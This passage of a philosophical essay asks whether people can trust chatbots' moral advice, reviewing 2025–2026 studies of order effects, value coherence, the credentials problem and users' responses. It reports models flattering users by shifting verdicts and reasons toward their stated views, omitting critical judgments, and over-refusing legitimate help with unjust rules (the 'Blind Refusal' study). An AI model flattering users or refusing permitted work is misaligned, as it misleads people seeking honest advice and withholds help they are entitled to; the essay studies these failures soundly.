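In June 2026, Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, published a large test of this kind on four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used 200 short dilemmas from *MoReBench*, half of them everyday human problems and half situations an AI agent might face. Each dilemma comes with one reason for an action and one against it. In one, the user needs a lot of supplies for a charity event, has little money, and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops.

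A scripted program played the user. It gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or two. In some versions it also stated a view ("I think I should buy the inexpensive items") or added a new consideration. It ended by asking "So what do I do?" These variations produced 60 conversations per dilemma for each model, or 48,000 in all.

The models could reply freely, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 rate each recommendation on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its ratings matched human ratings exactly 86% of the time in a sample of 200, while the two human raters matched each other 94% of the time. Using Gemini to rate Gemini models is a weakness, although those models did not do especially well in the study.

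All four models distinguished small talk from relevant facts. When the user brought up the weather, the average rating moved by less than 0.03, while a relevant new fact moved it by as much as 0.66. Kilov and colleagues similarly found that distractions do little to change which moral features a model lists.

The models were much less robust to changes in how the user presented the original two reasons. Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages reversed it in 10–24%. Their recommendations tended to favour whichever reason came last, but on average this bias was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages.

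The table converts the study's estimates into odds ratios. Each figure is the factor by which a change multiplies the odds of a more favourable recommendation, so 1 means no effect. If a model's recommendation is equally likely to fall above or below some point on the scale, a factor of 1.66 raises its chance of falling above that point from 50% to 62%.

| Model | Favourable reason last, separate messages | Favourable reason last, one message | User favours the action instead of opposing it |
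|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

None of the effects in the one-message column is statistically significant, and neither is Claude's response to the user's view. The seller can therefore avoid most of the order bias by putting everything he knows in his first message.

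The researchers ran each conversation only once, and identical prompts can get different answers even at temperature zero, so an unknown share of the reversals may be due to chance. Chance can't explain the preference for the last reason, since random changes would favour each reason equally often. But a random reversal is as bad for the seller as a systematic one. If 22% of recommendations reverse, the model can be at most 89% reliable on these cases, and if 13% reverse, at most 93.5%.

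These limits apply to dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and models are probably steadier on easy questions. Tennant and colleagues did not test people on the same conversations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases changes philosophers' verdicts too, so the seller can't assume that his own judgment would be steadier.

### Arguing for what the user prefers

When the user stated a view, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average. The largest average shift is 6.5% of the scale's two-point length. It could come from about half of the answers moving one step, or from about one in twelve moving by 1.5 points, the largest shift in any single case. The second would be much worse for the few users it affected.

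A model shows what Tennant and colleagues call "moral deliberative sycophancy" when it adapts its justification, as well as its verdict, to the user's view. Suppose the seller tells his chatbot that he thinks he should take the $300. It answers that the deal was informal, that his uncle has time to find another laptop, and that the money would pay for better equipment. If he had said he thought he should keep his promise, it would have answered that trust within a family is worth more than $100.

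A grader who read either answer alone could reasonably give it high marks, because each raises sensible considerations and makes no obvious mistake. The problem appears only when someone compares the two conversations. The facts are the same in both, so the chatbot must be changing how much weight it gives trust depending on what the seller wants to hear. A rubric such as *MoReBench*'s therefore can't detect this kind of sycophancy when applied to one answer at a time.

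The researchers also had a model flag language in the justifications that rationalised the user's view. In one flagged reply, Gemini 3.1 explained why "immediate constraints" absolved the charity shopper of "sweatshop guilt". Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, particularly in the next reply, and models whose verdicts shifted more also used more of it. But some also appeared when the user had stated no view, so the evidence that verdicts shift towards the user's view is stronger than the evidence that models tailor their reasons.

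Claude was the exception on sycophancy, but it was the least responsive to relevant new facts. In the everyday dilemmas, such facts changed its rating by at most 0.4 points. In the AI-agent dilemmas, new reasons to act changed it by only 0.15 on average. In one conversation, a user had discovered abuses at a holiday resort and reported that armed guards were searching everyone who left. Claude told the user to stay safe, but added that the conversation had "escalated constraints to justify inaction" and recommended exposing the resort later.

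That seems like good advice, and some suspicion of an increasingly implausible story is reasonable. Tennant and colleagues say Claude may have recognised the conversation as a test. Either way, a model can resist pressure by giving too little weight to anything new, so a low sycophancy score is reassuring only if the model still responds to good reasons.

A model can also be sycophantic by leaving out its judgment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models that judged the poster to be in the wrong when evaluating the post independently often left that judgment out of their reply to the poster. The study appeared in August, two months after Tennant's, but the models it names are mostly older. Its results suggest that the seller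 might get a franker answer by presenting his dilemma as someone else's, though changing the narrator can also alter a verdict for other reasons.

### Earlier failures

Some of the most dramatic instability appears in models that are now several generations old. Takemoto gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and concluded that most of the models, like most people, preferred saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and obtained almost identical results. But relabelling the two options often reversed the model's preferences.

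Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's scenarios did not spread each characteristic evenly between the labels. If the outcome in which young people survive is "Case 1" in 70% of the scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favour the young. When they balanced the labels, some models no longer had significant preferences on several characteristics and seemed to choose at random. On scenarios that were not dilemmas, accuracy stayed high however they worded the question.

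Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models of that period with people in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. They also had a larger yes-no bias, meaning that their advice depended more than people's did on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it.

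These results and the 2026 reversal rates come from tests too different to show whether models have improved, though they may well have. Oh and Demberg's prompt required a one-word choice between two crashes, while the models in Tennant's study could discuss an everyday problem at length and recommend a compromise.

### Does a better option always do better?

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) reports the results of MINT's ladder test of coherence. Each ladder contains seven versions of a statement, ordered from the least to the most worth choosing. One ladder, for example, begins with a faint flicker of contentment.

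The test used 100 ladders and compared every rung with the same 30 other statements. Each model made each comparison 20 times, with the order of the two statements reversed in half of them. This gives a win rate for each rung against each statement, so each model has 3,000 sequences of seven win rates, one for each pairing of a ladder with a statement. A sequence passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. For example, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 0.48, because the model would have chosen a better option less often than a worse one.

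The score is the percentage of sequences that pass, so a higher score means more coherence. (Lazar's post describes it as the percentage of violations, but the figures he quotes make sense only as passes.) These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
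| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. GLM-4.5 scored far higher than GLM-4.5 base, the same model before post-training, which suggests that post-training produces much of the coherence. Bigger models were not reliably more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4. This counts against the claim by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that coherent values emerge as models grow. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

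The test is strict because a small fall in the win rate at any of a sequence's six steps fails the whole sequence. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 80% would mean a fall at about 4% of steps. The average score would mean a fall at about 8% of steps, and the base model's score of 10% would mean a fall at about 32%. The best models are therefore closer to full coherence than they appear from their scores.

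The models still contradict themselves. In a failed sequence, a model may choose the fifth rung of a ladder over the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often than the fifth when each is paired with the same outside statement. Confusion about which rung is better can't explain most of these failures, because when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97% of the time.

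The test is lenient in another way, because a sequence that never rises also passes. If a model always prefers saving a life to any amount of contentment, the contentment ladder has a win rate of zero at every rung. That is coherent, but we learn little from it about how the model treats different degrees of contentment. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend across the rungs, so at least 22% must have passed without one. The base model showed a significant trend in 87% of its sequences but rarely got all seven rungs in order.

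Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for ladders about life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more real disagreement about the last two. If so, models may be least coherent on the questions people most want advice about. But these scores measure preferences between statements rather than judgments of right and wrong, and models could be more or less coherent in their moral judgments.

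### Principles and reasons

A coherent adviser should also apply the principles it gives. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) set out to test a similar skill. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three major moral theories, gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked them to supply the rest.

One argument concerns a machine that guarantees a life of pleasure cut off from reality. If pleasure and pain were the only things that mattered in themselves, refusing the machine would be irrational. Refusing it is not irrational, so they are not the only things that matter in themselves. A model given these premises should be able to state that conclusion.

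The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1, but much of the shortfall came from the format. The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. If a question has one correct conclusion and a model lists it along with three others, the first share is 0.25, the second is 1, and F1 is 0.4. A model that understands the argument can therefore score low because it adds conclusions the question did not call for.

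Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for a new group of five models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Giving all five models the same improved instructions raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the format that suited each one best, although picking the best format afterwards exaggerates the improvement. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap reflects poor reasoning, because no human experts took the test and the automated grader agreed only moderately with a human one.

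Models scored almost as well at finding conclusions without the encyclopedia passage, and often better, probably because they already knew these famous arguments. We can therefore learn little from the test about whether a model that states a principle about promises would apply it to a new case about a laptop.

Models also justify their choices differently depending on when they give their reasons. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, on 640 trolley-style dilemmas. The models appealed more to duties, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable, when they reasoned before choosing, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards.

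Anyone who asks for a verdict and then for the principle behind it, as in the coherence test described earlier, may therefore get a different principle from the one the model would have given if it had reasoned first. The study doesn't establish that either set of reasons is false, because the models made separate decisions under the two sets of instructions. A tester can at least ask both ways and check which set of reasons better predicts the model's verdicts on new cases.

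A mixture of reasons within one answer is less worrying. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned in four steps, and another model scored how far each step drew on each of five moral theories. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55–58% of the time. But the scores were spread almost evenly over the theories, so a small shift in emphasis could change which one led. The models were also instructed to consider several perspectives in the third step.

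In a separate test of six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that step-by-step answers matched the benchmarks' human labels 60.8% of the time when the models could combine moral theories and 53.4% when they had to use one. This fits Queloz's suspicion that no single simple principle covers all of ethics. But answers that frequently switched theories were more vulnerable to attempts to argue the model out of its verdict.

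A model's moral judgments can also be too stable. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to do so. They based the cases on real requests from internet forums and excluded any where helping would cause harm. They also included control cases where a model would be right to refuse.

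According to Lazar, the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. xAI's Grok distinguished the two kinds of case just as poorly, but it erred toward helping, including with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished them better, though they also refused too often. Lazar blames post-training that teaches models to obey rules, and thinks the models are capable of doing better.

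A test that only reworded these requests might have rated the GPT models as highly robust, because their answers hardly changed. But the answers stayed the same even when the rule had no authority and they should have changed. Similarly, a model that told every seller to honour every deal would pass any test that only reordered the seller's sentences, but it would give the wrong answer if the seller's uncle had released him from the promise.

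### What would settle the point

The 2026 results show that the models tested are not fully stable on hard cases. They don't show whether the models are less stable than people, or how much newer models have improved. Researchers could find out by running matched conversations with newer models and with people, and by repeating each conversation unchanged several times. If a model reverses its verdict in 5% of unchanged repeats and 20% of reordered ones, order is causing most of the reversals. If both figures are 20%, the model is erratic, and taking the majority verdict from several replies should help when it clearly leans one way.

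Tests of sycophancy need a similar control. In Tennant's study, the conversations with a stated view also contained an extra exchange, which could have affected the answers by itself. The last column of the first table avoids this problem by comparing users who favoured the action with users who opposed it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), from October, describes a more general solution. The researchers plant a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" in the model's previous reply, and the user then adds either a line of pressure or a neutral line before asking for a final answer. If the model abandons the planted verdict equally often after both, the pressure did not cause the change.

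Researchers could also ask a model to compare a broken promise that costs an uncle $10, $100 or $1,000 with a fixed set of other wrongs. The model should never judge the broken promise less serious as the cost rises. To test principles, they could run the coherence procedure described earlier on unfamiliar cases. Some of the changes between cases should be irrelevant and others should require a different answer, so that a model fails if it never changes its answer or if it changes its answer erratically.

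If newer models did at least as well as careful people on these tests, instability would no longer be a reason to trust one's own judgment over theirs. Even if they still reversed their advice on one hard case in five, a person with much worse judgment could gain by following them. But that person should put the case to the model in both orders, in separate conversations, and defer to neither answer if they conflict.

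## Whether anyone can know that a machine is morally reliable

Suppose the seller puts his case to the chatbot in both orders, in separate conversations, and it recommends keeping the promise each time. He has ruled out a mistake caused by the order. But a chatbot can also be consistently wrong, and every argument for deferring to it depends on how often its answers are right.

The seller could check the track record of many kinds of adviser. If a weather forecaster predicts rain on 100 days and it rains on only 50 of them, someone who knows no meteorology can see that she is a poor forecaster. But to score the chatbot's answer about the laptop, the seller would already have to know whether he ought to keep his promise. He could compare its answer with other people's, but those are moral judgments too.

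### The credentials problem

The credentials problem is the difficulty of identifying a moral expert without already knowing the moral answers. Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that nobody can solve it, because people who need good moral advice can't recognise it. Other philosophers, including McGrath, have argued that moral experts are hard to find for roughly this reason.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if outsiders have no way to test its results and it has no link to another subject whose results they can test. Car repair isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the car starts again. Particle physics has no such results of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality is one of the most likely examples of an island, because an immoral person won't recognise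 a good recommendation as good, and no other subject seems to depend on moral results. Checking whether moral views lead to better lives wouldn't give outsiders a test, because deciding which lives are better already takes some moral judgment.

The credentials problem would remain even if everyone agreed that moral experts exist. Most of the 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries covered by *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* think they do exist, but they disagree about what moral expertise consists in. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that it consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, nobody could fully check an expert's credentials without first working out which theory that is.

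Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion because experts also need help from other experts. A person with a fairly reliable moral sense may be able to pick a good adviser and learn from her. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad adviser, who will make him worse. Advisers can therefore improve decent judgment but can't be relied on to correct bad judgment.

### Why agreement is a poor test

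Some arithmetic supports Nguyen's reply. Suppose an evaluator gets 80% of yes-or-no moral questions right, a machine gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 76% of the questions (0.8 × 0.95) and both wrong on 1% (0.2 × 0.05), so they agree on 77%. If a second machine were right only 60% of the time, she would agree with it on 56%. Over a few hundred questions she could easily tell the two machines apart, even though the first is a better judge than she is.

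The test fails when a machine has learned to answer as she does:

| Machine | Right answers | Agreement with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes, very good | 95% | 77% |
| Unrelated mistakes, as good as she is | 80% | 68% |
| Unrelated mistakes, poor | 60% | 56% |
| Copies the evaluator | 80% | 100% |

If she chooses the machine that agrees with her most, she will choose the copy, which can't correct any of her mistakes. She will also think the best machine is wrong on the 23 questions in 100 where they disagree, but it is right on 19 of those.

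Very high agreement should worry her. She makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, so a machine that agrees with her on 95 of them must share at least 15 of her mistakes. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers may be pushing it towards the bottom row of the table.

Lower agreement is hard to interpret too. If she doesn't know whether her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, a machine that agrees with her 77% of the time could be right anywhere from 57% to 97% of the time.

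For someone with bad judgment, the test favours worse machines even when the mistakes are unrelated. A person who gets only 30% of the questions right will agree with the machine that is right 95% of the time on 32% of them, but he will agree on 62% with a machine that is right only 20% of the time. If he trusts the second machine, his views will get worse, and he will then be even more impressed by bad advice. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber" and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. Users who try several chatbots and keep the one whose moral advice seems most sensible run the same risk.

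Adding a third judge can help. Suppose another person gets 70% of the questions right, and all three judges make unrelated mistakes. She agrees with the first evaluator on 62% of the questions and with the machine on 68%. We can then work out how good the machine is from the three agreement rates, without an answer key. First, double each rate and subtract one. This gives 0.54 for the first evaluator and the machine, 0.36 for the second evaluator and the machine, and 0.24 for the two people. The machine's score on the same scale is

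√(0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24) = 0.9,

which corresponds to being right 95% of the time.

This doesn't solve the credentials problem, because we still have to assume that the judges are better than chance. The three agreement rates would be exactly the same if the judges were right 20%, 5% and 30% of the time. We also have to assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If all three grew up with the same prejudice, they will agree about it, and the calculation will count their shared mistakes as correct judgments.

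### What agreement among models shows

The seller might try the same idea by asking a second model. When a chatbot with 90% reliability condemned the sale, his probability that it was wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.79, because 27 of every 34 acts condemned in such cases are wrong. If the second model is equally reliable and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will also condemn, on average, 24.3 of those 27 wrong acts but only 0.7 of the 7 permissible ones. If it condemns the sale too, his probability should therefore rise to 24.3/25, or about 0.97.

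If the second model always gives the same answer as the first, its verdict adds nothing, and he should stay at 0.79. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. One simple way to represent this is to suppose that the second model copies the first on some share of questions and judges independently on the rest:

| Share of answers the second model copies | Probability that the sale is wrong after both condemn it |
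|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

This can happen without one model copying another. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so a common moral mistake in that text could end up in all of them. Developers also use similar methods to grade the models' answers.

In the study publicised by the Ash Center, four models agreed in nearly 87% of trials. If each trial had two options and the models' mistakes were independent, each model would have to be right about 97% of the time to agree this often. They seem unlikely to be that accurate on tragic trade-offs, which may have no right answer. A shared tendency seems a more likely explanation for the agreement.

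The seller can also cause chatbots to agree with each other by stating his own view. In Tennant's study, three of the four models shifted towards the view the user had stated. If the seller tells several chatbots that he thinks he should take the $300, some of their agreement will just reflect his opinion.

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. If one model condemns the sale and an equally reliable, independent model approves it, the verdicts cancel out and he is back at 0.30. He also learns that at least one model is wrong, assuming the question has a single answer.

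Researchers could estimate how closely two models' mistakes are related by testing both on questions with known answers, such as factual questions and clear moral cases. If each model gets 10% wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 8%, they share 80% of their mistakes. The models might share more mistakes on hard moral questions, however.

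### What coherence adds

A contradiction proves that a model has made some mistake, but a coherent model can still be wrong throughout. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good or a bad moral judge, and knows that 90% of good ones and 60% of bad ones pass a coherence test. If the chatbot passes, his probability that it is good should rise from 0.50 to 0.60. If the chatbot fails, that probability should drop to 0.20, so failing is more informative than passing. If developers then train their models to pass the test, so that 90% of the bad ones pass as well, his probability should stay at 0.50 whether the chatbot passes or fails.

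Coherence is better evidence that judgments are correct when they come from separate sources. If three witnesses who haven't spoken to each other describe the same car, they are probably right, even if none of them is very reliable. A single witness who describes the same car three times shows only that he is consistent. A model's verdicts are more like the single witness's descriptions because they all come from the same training.

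### Checks that don't require the answer in advance

Sinhababu argues in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* that we can estimate how reliable a moral belief is without assuming any moral truths. One way is to check whether the process that produced the belief also produces contradictions, since these make it less reliable regardless of which belief is true. The other is to see how well the same process does on non-moral questions.

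He imagines Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after his death and expects a future society to revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but says it has never misled him about freezing his head. This defence is bad because Ed has every reason to expect wishful thinking to mislead him about that too.

A good record carries over in the same way to cases that can't yet be checked. Centuries before spacecraft could check, astronomers trusted what the telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it worked for distant objects on Earth. In 1676, Ole Rømer used a telescope to time an eclipse of one of those moons, and his estimate of the speed of light was within 30% of the true value.

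Under Sinhababu's argument, a chatbot's excellence at mathematics and medicine gives us reason to trust it about promises only if the same process produces both kinds of answer. A telescope meets this condition because it works by the same optics whether it points at a ship or a moon. But developers can train a model in mathematics by rewarding correct answers, whereas for moral advice they have to reward answers that raters prefer or that fit a written document. The *MoReBench* results also gave little sign that skill in mathematics carries over to moral reasoning. The argument better supports expecting bad habits to carry over. If a chatbot praises hopeless business plans because users seem keen on them, we should expect it to flatter people about their moral choices too.

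Several other checks are possible, and each covers part of the problem.

Testing a model on clear moral cases can rule out a terrible adviser. If it judges 300 new clear cases without a mistake, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1%. The cases have to be new. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they surveyed used fixed sets of cases, and they warn that newer models may have been trained on widely available ones.

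It is hard to infer how reliable a model is on hard moral cases from how it does on clear ones. Sinhababu notes that eyesight can be reliable in daylight and unreliable in moonlight, and that we can use the decline to predict how it will do in the dark. A tester could likewise arrange moral cases by how many people agree about them. If a model's accuracy falls from 99% to 95% to 85% as the cases become less clear, she shouldn't expect it to be above 85% on the hardest ones. But her answer key also becomes less reliable as agreement falls. McGrath has argued that we don't know a controversial moral claim if we have no more reason to think our opponents are mistaken than to think we are. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges that argument. If McGrath is right, the tester can score the model only on uncontroversial questions, where people least need its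 advice.

Mistakes about facts and logic are easier to find. If a chatbot tells the seller that his uncle can't have relied on the deal because nobody relies on spoken agreements, he can see that this reason is false without settling what he owes his uncle. The verdict might still be right, but that reason doesn't support it.

This check may be more powerful than it seems. Davia and Palmira argue that in the typical puzzle cases about moral deference, two people with the same non-moral facts, ability and freedom from bias are peers. If that holds generally, a machine can be a better moral judge than the seller only by knowing more, reasoning better or being less biased, and researchers can test for all three. In one of their examples, a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student asks a colleague to grade the student's paper. The teacher knows that she is less biased, even though he doesn't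 know what grade the paper deserves.

Advice about narrower questions may also be easier to check. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, argue that the case against moral expertise looks stronger than it is because philosophers focus on overall verdicts about what is right. A chatbot might be good at predicting which messages would humiliate the uncle, and the uncle could confirm its predictions. It would then have a track record on something that matters morally, though not on how much it matters.

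Another check is whether people accept the model's arguments after scrutiny. Their acceptance is weak evidence if they have only read the argument, since a chatbot can write a convincing case for either side. It is better evidence if they have also heard the best reply someone else can write, particularly if they stand to lose by accepting the argument.

Finally, testers can see whether later reflection supports the model's verdicts. They could record a person's and the model's answers to 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, without showing her the model's. A year later, after she has read and talked about the issues without using a chatbot, they would ask her again. Suppose she and the model originally disagreed on 50 dilemmas, and she has changed her mind on 15 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, all 15 changes bring her into agreement with the model, so the testers also need to know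 how often she changed her mind on the 50 dilemmas where they had agreed. If she did so only 3 times, the model's verdicts were a good sign of where reflection would take her. If she did so 15 times there too, the verdicts were no help in predicting how she would change her mind.

### Moral truth, or what the user would accept on reflection

The reflection test measures whether a model can predict what a person would come to think, which isn't obviously the same as being right. A machine could be reliable about moral truth, or about what its user would accept after full reflection, in something like wide reflective equilibrium.

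The second target is easier to test because people can reflect further and report where they end up. The test is still imperfect because a year of reading is far from full reflection, and if a person could reach more than one equilibrium, there may be no single answer for the model to predict.

For moral realists, the two targets can differ, because a person can reflect perfectly and still be wrong about the moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists think reflective equilibrium is evidence of moral truth. If they are right, the second target is an imperfect test of the first.

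*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) examines an argument by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce that realists also have to answer. Evolution shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Street and Joyce conclude that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. If they are right, realists can't even use clear cases to test a machine, because they have no justified answers to score it against. A model that learned its morals from human writing would inherit the same problem.

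Constructivists think moral truths depend on the practical commitments of agents, so for them the two targets are much closer. Davia and Palmira distinguish several versions. If each person's commitments determine what is right for that person, a chatbot could be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Testers would then need to know whether the chatbot can adjust to different moral outlooks, which only 13 of the 69 papers in Snoswell's survey examined. Christine Korsgaard thinks that being an agent at all commits everyone to the same basic morality. On her view there is one set of answers, and we can check a machine's verdicts by reasoning about what agency requires. In David Velleman's intermediate version, all agents share a limited core of moral themes.

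The views also differ about how to treat bad starting points. Suppose a machine could perfectly predict where a Klan member's reflection would end, and it would end in consistent racism. A realist can say that the machine predicts his reflection accurately but gives him terrible moral advice. A constructivist who ties moral truth entirely to each person's commitments seems to have to say that the advice is reliable. Korsgaard can avoid this conclusion if she is right about what agency requires.

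I doubt many people would accept the second answer, and the uncle has no reason to. He wants to know whether the seller ought to keep the promise, not whether the seller would eventually feel comfortable breaking it.

### When deference would be justified

These points and the earlier arguments give six conditions for deferring to a chatbot's moral verdict. Each condition needs a different kind of evidence.

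1. The chatbot is more reliable than the user on this kind of question. Enoch's argument from moral risk depends on this, and Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tells users to hold back outside a machine's validated area. Researchers could give chatbots and ordinary users the same new cases about, say, promises within families. They would then compare their mistakes on the clear cases, and their errors of fact and logic on the rest.
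2. The evidence for its reliability goes beyond its agreement with the user. This condition comes from the credentials problem that Cholbi and Nguyen describe. The checks on facts, bias and later reflection would help to meet it, provided the testers choose the cases and the scoring before they see the model's answers.
3. The verdict is robust. Lazar and Tennant's group supply this condition, and it is the easiest to test. The user can reorder the facts and repeat the question, and researchers can check that the verdict changes when a relevant fact does.
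4. The chatbot's mistakes are partly independent of the user's, and of those of any other adviser he counts as support. This follows from the agreement calculations, and Knutzen's worry about everyone relying on one source points the same way. Counting shared mistakes on questions with known answers would give an estimate.
5. There is no sign of sycophancy or of the developer's interests. Tennant's matched conversations test for the first, and Lange's exception for systematic bias covers both. Lange suggests that machines may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they face no economic pressure, but the companies that train them do. Testers could ask whether a company acted wrongly, then swap the developer's name for a competitor's and see whether the verdict changes.
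6. The user has no strong reason to think the verdict is wrong. Sliwa's patient has such a reason when her doctor recommends cyanide, and Lange makes an exception for reasons the machine probably didn't consider. Only the user can settle this one. He can add the missing fact in a new conversation, without saying which answer he prefers, and see whether the verdict changes.

Most of the research in Snoswell's survey compares models' verdicts with human ones, which does little to show that the second condition is met. Tests of robustness and sycophancy provide better evidence, but a model could pass them and still have bad values.

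It is reasonable to ask for more evidence that a model is morally reliable than that a friend is. Few people test their friends in the way these conditions require, and Sliwa thinks it is easy to know that a friend has good moral judgment. Much of what we know about friends also comes from agreeing with them, but we have usually seen them act as well as talk, sometimes against their own interests. We also know roughly how people's characters carry over from one situation to the next. Someone who has been fair about money for twenty years is unlikely to recommend something monstrous tomorrow. We know much less about how a model's good answers in familiar cases carry over to strange ones.

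The seller can't run most of these tests himself and would have to rely on people who have. Nguyen points out that we can trust an aeronautical engineer's licence without understanding her work because planes rarely crash. A certificate of a chatbot's moral reliability would have no such evidence behind it on hard moral questions. It could reasonably cover the things outsiders can check, such as whether the chatbot gets its facts right, handles clear cases and gives the same answer whether or not the user wants the $300.

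## How people respond to machine moral advice

A certificate like that would help the seller only if he relied more on chatbots that had earned one. The case for deference assumes that people can defer more to good sources than to bad ones. The middle view assumes that they can weigh a verdict and judge the reasons given for it. Researchers have tested both assumptions on several thousand people, with discouraging results for both.

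### Early results from the trolley problem

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people in the United States the contradictory answers they had collected from ChatGPT. Each participant read an argument for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged either the footbridge case or the case in which someone diverts the trolley. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that judgments moved towards the advice in both cases, and that the advice reversed the majority view in the footbridge case. Attributing the text to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference.

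Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read, so many of them must have underestimated its influence. They estimated that only 67% of the other participants would have judged the same way without the advice.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. The study also did not include a comparison group without advice.

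Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group in Japan that received no advice. Advice changed people's answers about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect in the footbridge case. Ikeda suggests that judgments based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. The comparison is loose because the 111 people without advice answered in a separate survey. Ikeda also found that people who habitually doubt their own decisions were more open to advice from both experts and AI. Participants' trust in AI was unrelated to how much its advice influenced them.

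### Distrusted advisers still persuade

Landes and colleagues ran three studies with everyday dilemmas. In the first, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, with advice for either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), and those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points lower.

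Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 on a 100-point scale), but the label had no significant effect on how far the advice moved them. This study alone is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter. Its figures imply that the advice's effect differed by about 2 points between the two labels, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

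*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) makes the finding more credible. In four studies, it found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice. In one, participants saw advice from both at once, and when the two conflicted, they went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it.

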